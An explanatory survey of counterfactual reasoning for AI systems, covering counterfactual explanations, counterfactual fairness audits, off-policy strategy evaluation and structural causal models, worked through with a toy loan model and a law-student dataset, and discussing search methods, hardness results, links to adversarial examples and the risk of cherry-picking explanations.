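# Counterfactual reasoning for explaining AI decisions, auditing fairness and testing strategies safely

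## Three kinds of what-if question about an AI system

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, such as "If the applicant had earned more, the bank would have approved the loan." Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all built theories of how such statements work. Since the early 2010s, researchers have also applied counterfactuals to AI systems in three ways. They explain a decision to the person it affects by naming a change that would have reversed it. They audit fairness by asking whether a decision depends on a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or the auditor bars as a basis for decisions). They also estimate how a new strategy would perform before exposing anyone to it.

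All of this work is called "counterfactual", which causes some confusion because the questions differ a lot in what it takes to answer them. Anyone with access to the system can get exact answers to some of them in a second. Others depend on a theory of how the world works, and that theory may be wrong.

A loan decision makes the differences easy to see. Whatever its internal workings, a trained model is a function: a description of a case goes in, and a decision (or a score that somebody turns into a decision) comes out. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a toy lender whose model takes two numbers, salary and bank balance, and grants the loan if

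salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. One can then ask three what-if questions. The first is what the model would have output if the salary field had held a bigger number. The second is what would have happened to this applicant if they had really earned more. The third is how the lender would have fared, over all its applicants, if it had used a different rule. The first two questions sound similar but have different answers.

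### What it takes to answer them

An input edit changes one value in a model's input, keeps the others fixed and runs the model again. It shows exactly what the model would output on the new input, and it requires access to the model but no knowledge of its internals. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) bases a form of explanation on this. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper's definition keeps every other variable fixed, and the method needs no knowledge of what causes what in the world. The paper states that such an explanation describes the beliefs of whoever makes the decision, which "need not reflect reality". For example, someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn would not have trusted them if they had been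 born under another sign. This is a fact about the truster and gives no evidence about Capricorns.

Asking what would have happened to the person is harder, because changing one fact about someone can change others. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to someone if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. An auditor can't test this just by changing the race field and running the model again, because race can affect other inputs too. In a city with a history of segregated housing, for example, the same person with a different race might well have had a different address, which the model may use. To include these effects, the auditor needs a causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and by how much. Nobody can check that causal model by rerunning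 the person's life.

The answer to a question about a strategy is usually an average over many cases. Here a strategy, which researchers call a policy, is a rule, possibly random, that chooses an action in each situation. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked how the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing would have performed if a different scoring model had been running while it collected its data. For some systems, the old data are enough to answer this kind of question directly. A company can find out how a new image classifier would have done last month by running it on last month's labelled images and counting the errors, because the images would have been the same whichever classifier the company had installed.

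Bottou and colleagues explain that replaying records like this requires knowing every function on the causal paths from what is changed to what is measured. With advertisements, one of those functions is how users decide to click. Engineers know how their own code ranks the ads, but they don't know this function. They can either build a simulator of the missing part or find records in which the old policy acted partly at random and reweight them to estimate what would have happened under the new policy.

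The toy lender shows why the randomness matters. Suppose it lowered its bar from 225,000 to 200,000. It would now lend to the applicant above and to others like them, but its records contain no evidence of whether they would repay, because the old rule refused them all. Collecting more years of records under that rule would not fill the gap.

The big advantage of averages is that a lender can measure them by randomly assigning applicants to the old bar or the new one and comparing the results. No such experiment is possible for a single applicant, who either got the loan that day or didn't. Bottou and colleagues note that randomized experiments can measure the averages they estimate, which spares them the "semantic subtleties" of counterfactuals about individual cases.

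### Closest worlds

Those subtleties are older than machine learning. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, which would make every counterfactual true, including both "if the salary had been higher, the bank would still have refused" and its opposite. The philosopher David Lewis proposed an influential solution in 1973, similar to a theory Robert Stalnaker published in 1968. Lewis ordered all the ways the world might have been by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is then true when B happens in the worlds most like ours where A happens. To judge "if my computer were off, the screen would be blank", one considers worlds where the computer is off and as little else as possible is different. This excludes worlds where somebody has also painted a landscape on the screen.

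The weak spot in Lewis's test is the word "resemble". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. Yet a world in which Nixon pressed it and the wiring failed is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's test makes the sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what should count toward resemblance. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature comes first, then matching actual events exactly for as long as possible, then avoiding even small breaches. Approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. This ranking makes the Nixon sentence true, because the wiring failure would require an extra small breach, but philosophers soon found other cases that the ranking gets wrong.

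Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" for the smallest change to an input that produces the wanted decision. This raises the problem of defining resemblance, because a computer can search for the closest input only after somebody has chosen how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open, noting that philosophers have long argued over such measures without reaching a consensus.

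### Structural causal models

For questions about a person, much of the technical work follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who put equations where Lewis had put resemblance. A structural causal model consists of the observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors with some probability distribution, and one equation for each observed variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and its background factor:

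Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the variable, paᵢ is the set of its direct causes (its "parents") and Uᵢ is the background factor. The equations run only from causes to effects. If savings depend on salary, a raise increases savings, but adding lottery winnings to savings doesn't increase salary, even though the equation can be solved for either.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant. The effects then follow through the other equations. This is different from observing a value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine. While the pressure gauge works, a low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler. If someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the boiler pressure does not change.

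Pearl's procedure for a single case combines an intervention with what one already knows about the case. It has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the facts of the case.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the other variables from the altered equations, using the background factors from the abduction step.

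The result is a structural counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues write it as P(Y_{Z←z}(U) | W = w), the probability of each value of Y had Z been z, given the observation W = w. Abduction ties the answer to an individual. Kaddour and colleagues point out that without it, an intervention describes a whole population, because the background factors still vary from person to person. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) makes the same distinction and adds that abduction without action is ordinary inference from evidence.

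### The loan, worked through

The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank falls 25,000 short. An input edit that changes only the salary must raise it to $100,000. An edit that changes only the balance needs to add just $5,000, because the lender multiplies the balance by five.

Now suppose, with Karimi and colleagues, that people save 30 per cent of their salary, plus or minus a personal factor U:

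balance = 0.3 × salary + U

The first step is abduction. Thirty per cent of the applicant's 75,000 salary is 22,500, and the actual balance is 25,000, so U must be 2,500, whatever the reason for the difference. The action step sets the salary to 85,000. The prediction step recomputes the balance as 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The lender's sum is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough.

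So a $10,000 raise in the causal model has the same effect as a $25,000 raise in the input edit. In the input edit, each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the sum. In the causal model, it also adds 30 cents to the balance, which the lender multiplies by five, so each extra dollar adds $2.50 to the sum and $10,000 adds $25,000.

Both answers are correct. The model refuses the input (85,000, 25,000) and accepts (100,000, 25,000). But the accepted input describes someone other than this applicant, someone who saves unusually little for their pay. Abduction on that input gives a U of −5,000, and Karimi and colleagues simulate a population in which U varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2,500. With a salary of $100,000, the actual applicant would have $32,500 in the bank and a sum of 262,500, far over the bar. The $100,000 figure is therefore useful for understanding how the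 model treats its inputs, while $85,000 is the salary that would have got this applicant the loan, provided the savings equation is right.

Leaving out abduction gives another result. If we pick a person at random from the simulated population and set their salary to $85,000, their balance will be 25,500 plus their U. They get the loan only if U is at least 2,500, which is one standard deviation above the average. About 16 people in 100 have a U that high. The applicant in the example is certain to get the loan at $85,000 within the model, because their U is already known from their balance.

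An input edit and a structural counterfactual sometimes agree. Raising the balance to $30,000 changes nothing else in this model, because the balance has no effect on the salary. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the two agree only when the changed variables have no effect on other variables. They think the word "counterfactual" is misleading for explanations that ignore causal effects, and suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead.

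### How much rests on the equations

A structural counterfactual is only as reliable as its equations. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that the answers depend strongly on the details of the model, down to how the background factors enter it. In the loan example, if people save 10 per cent of their salary instead of 30, the same applicant has a personal factor of 17,500 and needs a salary of about $91,700. If salary has no effect on savings, the required salary is $100,000, the same as for the input edit. The applicant's two numbers fit all of these equations perfectly, so they can't be used to tell which is right.

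Data on many people would help, unless something unobserved, such as a rich family, affects both salary and savings. Karimi and colleagues assume that no such hidden common cause exists and that the equations can be solved backwards, so that abduction yields exactly one value for each background factor. When several values fit the facts, abduction gives a probability distribution over possible backgrounds, and the counterfactual answer is also a distribution.

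Pearl's procedure may not always capture what people mean, however. In a case from Eric Hiddleston (2005), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lighting a cannon produces a flash and a bang at the same moment, and nobody has lit it. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true, because a flash would have meant that somebody had lit the cannon. Pearl's procedure makes the sentence false because it sets the flash directly, cuts its link to the lighting, and leaves the cannon unlit and silent. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative that keeps the causal laws intact and lets the background conditions differ instead. On that reading, "had the applicant earned more" might imply a longer career or different training, and perhaps different saving habits. That seems wrong for working out what a raise would achieve, but it may be right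 for imagining how the applicant would have come to earn more.

The table shows what each use changes and what it keeps the same. The fairness row covers audits that trace the effects of changing an attribute, though fairness audits can also simply edit the input, such as by swapping the name on a job application.

| Use | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | One or more values in the model's input | The model and all the other input values |
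| Auditing fairness to a person | The protected attribute and everything it influences | The model, the person's background factors and the remaining causal equations |
| Testing a strategy | The policy that chooses the actions | The mix of cases that come up, and how outcomes respond to actions |

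## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

The toy lender's rule fits on one line, so anyone can work out by hand what change would have got the applicant a loan. A neural network may contain thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, so anyone explaining one of its decisions has to search for a change to the input that would reverse it.

Wachter and colleagues defined the counterfactual explanation that most later work looks for. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Any refusal has many such explanations. If an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, £60,000 probably would have too. The ideal explanation changes the input values as little as possible.

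The search for it is training turned around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs match the right answers. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the example until the output matches a target. Write x for the original input, x′ for the edited one, f for the model, y′ for the target output and d for a measure of distance. The search then solves

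min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, the program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

In the toy lender, f is the salary plus five times the balance, the target is 225 (in thousands of dollars), and the applicant scores 200. A $5,000 change in balance and a $15,000 change in salary each count as one unit of distance. With λ at 0.001, the best edit adds only $1,000 to the balance and leaves the applicant $20,000 short of the target, because a λ this small gives little weight to missing it. With λ at 0.01, the best edit adds $4,600 and falls $2,000 short. With λ at 0.1, it adds $4,960 and falls $200 short. As λ grows, the edit approaches $5,000, the exact amount needed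 to reach the target.

With a neural network, the search can settle on an edit that no small adjustment improves, even when a better one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Measuring distance

As a first choice for d, to be refined for the task at hand, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features (the separate values in the input), after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

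d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of salary is the median distance between people's salaries and the median salary. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD puts dollars and exam points on a common scale, which measures a change against the usual differences between people. Using medians also keeps a few millionaires from distorting the scale. If more than half the people share a value for a feature, its MAD is zero and the formula fails, so many yes/no fields need a separate rule.

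Absolute differences, unlike squared ones, tend to produce edits that change few features. In the toy lender example, the MAD is $15,000 for salary and $5,000 for balance. Adding $5,000 to the balance gives a distance of 1, adding $25,000 to the salary gives 1.67, and any mixture of the two falls in between. The smallest edit therefore changes only the balance. If d squares the differences, the first few dollars of change in any feature add almost nothing to the distance, so spreading the change across features reduces the total. The smallest edit then adds about $6,600 to the salary and $3,700 to the balance. With fifty features, a squared distance may well yield an explanation that changes all fifty.

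Adding up the features separately treats them as unrelated, which would be a mistake when predicting how a raise would affect this applicant. Wachter and colleagues defend it as a way to help people check their records for errors, because a typing mistake in the salary field doesn't change the balance field.

### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues' main demonstration uses data on law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicts a student's first-year grades from race (coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students), earlier grade-point average and score on the law-school entrance exam. Fairness researchers use this dataset because models trained on it are biased against black students. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues searched for the nearest input that would get an average prediction, which is 0.

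The third student is black, with a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction of −0.77. The table gives the grade average, exam score and race of the nearest input under each of three distance measures.

| Distance measure | Race free to take any value | Race clamped to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
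| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The search treats race as a number like any other, so it produces values such as −0.3 or 0.4 that describe nobody. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, then keep whichever result is closer to the original. Confining race to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the negative values but leave the fractions.

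Clamping also makes it obvious that plain squared differences can produce impossible grade averages. The third student needs a 5.3, the fifth needs an 8.4, and the second, whose prediction was above average, needs a −1.6. This distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, although grade averages vary by about a point among these students and exam scores by 30. Scaling by the standard deviation gives believable grade averages, and the MAD version leaves all five unchanged.

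That last version gives the final explanations. The first, second and fifth students, all white, would have had an average prediction with exam scores of 34.0, 32.4 and 34.9. For the first two, these are lower than their real scores. The third student would have needed a score of 33.5 instead of 28.0, and the fourth 35.8 instead of 28.5. Both are black and would also have needed to be white.

The explanations for the black students are evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. Every change adds to the distance, so the nearest edit would leave race alone unless changing it helped. But an explanation that leaves race out doesn't show that race has no effect, since the white students' explanations never mention it and come from the same model. The predictions also suggest that race has an effect. The fifth student has lower grades than the third and an exam score almost ten points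 lower, but gets a better prediction (−0.57). A counterfactual explanation describes one way to change the decision, and the model may depend on many features that stay the same in that change. Wachter and colleagues think that statistics on many decisions are better for finding systematic bias.

If the search changed race to reverse a decision, we can infer that the model uses race, but only if the search found the smallest change that works. A search that got stuck on a larger change might have altered race unnecessarily. An auditor can easily check this by restoring the original race, keeping the other changes, and seeing whether the output changes.

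### Other ways to search

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews 39 papers and sorts the search methods partly by how much access to the model each one needs.

Most of the methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, need gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input affects the output. They make the search efficient but exist only for models whose output varies smoothly, which excludes decision trees. Categories such as occupation are also hard to handle. Clamping, which holds a category at one value during the search, needs a separate run for every value of every category and soon becomes impractical.

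DiCE, a widely used method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for several explanations at once. Its objective includes a term that rewards differences between the explanations, so an applicant might see one about income and another about debts. DiCE then simplifies each explanation by restoring the changed features to their original values, starting with those that changed least, for as long as the decision stays reversed.

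Someone with full access to a model's internals can translate the model into constraints for a solver. Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Linear constraints and one yes/no variable per unit describe such a network exactly, and an integer-programming solver can then search for the nearest input with a different output. Satisfiability solvers do a similar search on logical formulas. Unlike gradient search, a solver that runs to completion can prove that no smaller change exists, but solvers handle only certain models, mainly tree-based ones and those built from linear pieces.

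An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. In that case, one option is Growing Spheres, which samples random points in ever wider shells around the original input until one gets a different decision. Another is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate edits and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best. These methods work on any model and handle categorical features well, but they don't guarantee that the edit they find is the smallest.

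All of these searches start from scratch for each person. Another approach is to train a second network to produce edits directly. For example, *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a generator with penalties for changing many features, for producing results far from other cases, and for breaking rules, such as by lowering someone's age.

### When the nearest change is hard to find

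*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys proven results on how hard it is to find the nearest change. For some models it is easy, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. These include a single weighted sum with a threshold (like the toy lender), a single decision tree, and any model in which raising an input can never lower the output. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box-shaped set of inputs, so a program can measure the distance to every box that gives a favourable decision.

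For neural networks with the on-or-off units described above, the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is also NP-hard for graph neural networks and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, even when each model is easy to handle alone. With 50 trees of eight leaves each, the output depends on which leaf the case reaches in every tree, and there can be up to 8⁵⁰ combinations, a 46-digit number. For nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by the most similar cases on record, the problem is easy with continuous features and straight-line distance, but hard with yes/no features or summed absolute differences.

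Artelt and colleagues prove that finding an edit that is nearly the smallest is, in the worst case, no easier than finding the smallest. Their theorems cover neural networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective (with λ fixed) within even a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial.

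These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular bank's model. For continuous features such as income, there is little theory, so nobody can say in general how close the popular gradient methods come to optimal. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to settle for a good explanation rather than the best one. That seems right for most purposes, but a bank that does so shouldn't tell applicants it has found the smallest change.

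The applicant also can't easily check whether the bank has offered the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study classifiers written as logical formulas with yes/no inputs. For these classifiers, one run is enough to check that a given edit reverses the decision, but checking that no smaller edit would do so is co-NP-complete, so again no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

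### Properties that conflict

Amgoud and Cooper mainly ask what an explanation method can guarantee. They list nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Some of the conflicts are obvious. For example, no explanation can consist only of facts about the case and also only of values that the case lacks. Other conflicts are hard to see without an example.

In one example, a classifier picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on any hot day. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema, as it does on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. Suppose we want to explain that decision by naming one or more features and guaranteeing that any other values for them would have changed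 it. Temperature alone fails because a mild day also gives the cinema, and activity alone fails because climbing on a freezing day does too. Naming both fails because a mild day and skiing also give the cinema. A method that requires this guarantee must therefore sometimes return no explanation.

All seven impossible combinations include the requirement that the method always return an answer. If a designer allows the method to sometimes report that no explanation of this kind exists, it can have any combination of the other properties.

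The properties sort explanations into five types, which differ in how much they promise. The names are Amgoud and Cooper's, slightly simplified.

| Type | What it promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without these values gets this decision | Beach: "hot" |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing these values in this case, by anything, changes the decision | Mild and climbing, so mountains: "climbing" |
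| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this decision | Cinema: "freezing and skiing" |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that this case lacks | Freezing and reading, so cinema: "hot" |
| Credulous sufficient | Putting these values into this case, with the rest fixed, changes the decision | Freezing and reading, so cinema: "skiing" |

Nearly all existing methods, including every one that minimises a distance, produce the last type, which guarantees the least. "If your friend liked skiing, you would be going to the mountains" is true on a freezing day but false on a mild one. Similarly, "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" is guaranteed only for one exact input, with every other field unchanged.

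### Guarantees for a whole region

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use solvers to produce a stronger kind of explanation, one that holds for many inputs at once. Their running example, put in terms of loans, is a lender that approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a job and savings. It refuses an applicant who has a job but no savings and no guarantor. One formal explanation is that the applicant would be approved with savings as long as they kept the job, with or without a guarantor. Another is that they would be approved with a guarantor, regardless of job or savings.

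Their program builds such explanations in two passes. In the first, every feature starts out free to change, and the program goes through them one at a time. If the solver finds that the decision can still flip with a feature held at its original value, that feature stays fixed from then on. This leaves a set of changes, none of which can be dropped, and an edited input that flips the decision. In the second pass, the program starts from this edited input and lets the unchanged features vary, one by one, as long as the solver can prove that the new decision holds whatever values they take. The number of solver calls grows in proportion to the number of features, though each call may be slow. The result may not be the smallest change overall, because a different set of features might be smaller.

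Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. On a laptop, an explanation took 2.1 seconds on average for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. They also tried to list every nearest input for the tree models, as Lewis's test would require because it covers all the closest worlds. They measured distance by the number of changed features. In 428 cases the program hit a five-minute limit, and one of the completed cases had 17,697 equally near inputs.

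The stronger guarantee did not require changing more features. For the trees, the formal explanations changed 1.97 features on average, compared with 2.31 for DiCE, 3.51 for Growing Spheres and 20.6 for Wachter's method. For the neural networks, the averages were 2.06, 2.08, 9.84 and 20.1 respectively. Wachter's method also failed to produce a working edit in 8 per cent of the tree cases and 11 per cent of the network cases.

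Wachter's method did poorly in this test even though its distance measure should favour few changes. Part of the reason is that the method minimises the total amount of change, not the number of features changed. The software used in the test also aimed for a predicted probability of 1, well past the point where the decision flips. It began each search from another person's record, so any feature that didn't end up exactly at the original person's value counted as changed. DiCE's tidying step deals with leftover differences like these.

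The value of the regional guarantee depends on the model. In the tree ensembles, 58 per cent of the features could take any value without changing the new decision. In the neural networks only 17 per cent could, and in about a fifth of cases the region was a single point. An optional step that moves the edited input further from the decision boundary raised the networks' 17 per cent to 22 and reduced the single-point cases to about one in eight. These networks had at most 1,121 adjustable numbers, so the results provide little evidence about models with billions.

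### The same search, used to fool a classifier

Computer scientists had been solving Wachter's optimisation problem for years before 2017 to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In one well-known case, researchers 3-D printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to look for a small change that moves the model's output to a chosen target. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, describing one such method as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent. It also derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be, and checks these on real datasets.

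In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in two ways. First, the model must misclassify an adversarial example, whereas a counterfactual explanation only needs to produce a different output, right or wrong. Second, a counterfactual explanation should be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example only needs to be close enough to pass for the original.

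In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank's form asks, among other things, how many pets the applicant has. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer outstanding loan. An applicant who wants to cheat might find that claiming two extra pets also works, and the bank probably won't check. But "with two more pets you would have got the loan" is also an accurate statement about the model, and it would be a very useful explanation for the engineer who maintains it, because it exposes a flaw. The search cannot separate the two uses, because the model contains no record of who really deserves a loan.

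Verma and colleagues point out that researchers who make adversarial examples usually want a change too faint to notice, which in an image means altering a great many pixels very slightly. An explanation should instead change a few things by an amount that someone can grasp. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that generating adversarial examples and generating counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, and argue that the difference lies in the meaning of what changes. An applicant can understand "if your salary had been higher", but "if pixel 4,017 had been 2 per cent brighter" explains nothing. They conclude that deep networks can't be explained satisfactorily until researchers can interpret their hidden layers, where meaningful concepts might be found.

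Researchers also disagree about what adversarial examples reveal. Freiesleben describes several theories. One is that they occupy pockets of improbable inputs that never appear in training or testing. Another, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that they exploit patterns that do help predict the right label but that people don't use. If so, a faint change to an image may accurately show what the model relies on, even though it is useless to a human reader.

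Wachter and colleagues lean towards the idea that altered images fall slightly outside the set of real ones. They conclude that a "closest possible world" has to be possible as well as close, and they say that counterfactuals won't be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better describe what real images look like.

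## Choosing among many valid explanations, and whether they last

A refusal usually has many valid explanations, but a search method returns only one or a handful. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob finds that Alice would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He also finds that she would have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, but Bob tells her only the first. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan, and she never learns about the second explanation.

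An explanation is valid if the change it describes reverses the decision. The usual criteria for choosing among valid explanations are closeness (a small total change), sparsity (few changed features) and plausibility (the changed input resembles a case that could occur). When a method offers several explanations at once, diversity measures how much they differ.

These criteria can disagree even in tiny examples. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five changed inputs would have got her the loan:

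| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| C | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| D | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

This example uses straight-line distance, with income and age each scaled from 0 to 1 over the values in the example, and a change of gender or job counted as 1. A's distance is therefore √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, and B's is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025. B has the smaller distance, although A makes fewer changes.

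We can still rule out C, D and E because A and B each dominate all three, meaning that each is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, pool the output of several search methods and keep only the explanations that no other dominates, which removes about 80 per cent of the candidates on average. To choose among the rest, they define an ideal explanation with the best score on every criterion (here, two changes and a distance of 1.025) and pick the real one nearest to it. On the raw numbers that is A. But if we first rescale both criteria to run from 0 to 1 across A and B, the two tie, so somebody again has to choose a scale.

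Before doing any of this, Stępka and colleagues discard explanations that change things a person can't change. If gender counts as one of those things, that removes A, D and E, and B beats C. B is much better advice for the applicant, but it hides any sign that the model treats men and women differently.

### Why there is no agreed measure

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for using any single measure except validity. One problem is that the criteria conflict, since the closest explanation lies right at the decision boundary while the most typical accepted cases tend to lie well inside it. Designers also build each method to do well on particular measures, then usually report that it beats older methods on those measures.

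*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and none was best overall. The method that found the closest explanations put them where real cases are less common, and DiCE changed the fewest features but also scored lower on plausibility. People's opinions don't settle which method is best either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated measures with ratings from 167 people. Only one measure correlated significantly with overall ratings, and the correlation was weak (0.307).

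### Keeping explanations realistic

In the toy lender example, the closest explanation describes an unlikely person. For the applicant with a $75,000 salary, it raises the balance by $5,000 to $30,000. In the simulated population, that balance implies a personal savings factor of 7,500, which is three standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 740 saves that much relative to their salary. A salary of $90,000 with a balance of $27,000 also just meets the threshold, and that balance is average for the salary. However, this explanation is 1.4 units away on the distance scale used earlier, instead of 1.

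A program that isn't given the savings equation has to learn from records what real cases look like. One way is to estimate a density, which is high where accepted cases are common and low where they are rare, and to penalise or forbid edits that land where it is low. The PPCEF method does this with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic records through reversible steps, so it can compute the density at any point.

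Another way is to use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. CCHVAE searches over the compressed numbers and rebuilds each candidate from them, so the candidates tend to resemble the training data.

FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, uses real records instead of invented ones. It links similar records and searches for a short path from the applicant to someone the model accepts, passing through regions with many records.

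Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues that focusing narrowly on plausibility can lead us to trust untrustworthy models. If a model relies on meaningless patterns, a search restricted to sensible-looking inputs will still return a sensible-looking explanation. Altmeyer prioritizes faithfulness by looking for explanations consistent with how the model behaves, then uses them in training so that the model learns to have plausible explanations.

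### Backtracking within limits

Someone with a causal model can get plausibility another way. Backtracking counterfactuals keep all the causal equations and let the background factors differ, so every alternative they produce is a case that the equations could have generated. The analyst has to supply a rule, called a kernel, for how much weight each alternative background gets. A common choice makes the weight of a background u* proportional to

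exp(−β · d(u*, u))

where u is the actual background, d is a distance and β controls how quickly the weight falls.

The choice of kernel can greatly change the explanation. In the loan example, the background consists of whatever sets the applicant's salary and the personal savings factor. Suppose the kernel is a bell curve that lets both vary equally. The most likely way for the applicant to have got the loan is then a salary $2,000 higher and a savings factor $4,000 higher. If the kernel lets salary vary four times as widely, the increases become $8,000 and $1,000. Data on real applicants generally can't show which kernel is right, because nobody observes the same person with two backgrounds.

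de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, add a second choice. They object that ordinary backtracking lets every background factor vary, including irrelevant ones and ones that the question is meant to hold fixed. In their version, the analyst lists the factors that may vary (the scope) and holds the rest at their actual values. If only the salary background may vary, the loan applicant needs a salary of $85,000, the same answer that Pearl's procedure gave. If only the savings factor may vary, they need a balance of $30,000, as in the input edit. If the scope contains only factors that don't affect the decision, the question has no answer.

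De Aguas and Jullum tried this on US census records, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For people with a negative prediction, they let only the background factor behind education vary. In the alternatives where the prediction flipped, education was almost always higher (a probability of 0.996, on average). But working hours were also longer with a probability of 0.77, and the occupation was different with a probability of 0.63. Education influences both in the causal model.

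The choice of kernel affected the probability of a flip more than the scope did. With the loosest kernel, the average probability was 7.6 per cent when only education's factor could vary and 8.9 per cent when every factor could. With the tightest kernel tested, these fell to 3.2 and 5.1 per cent. The causal graph came from earlier research that used these records as a benchmark, and nobody has established that it is correct.

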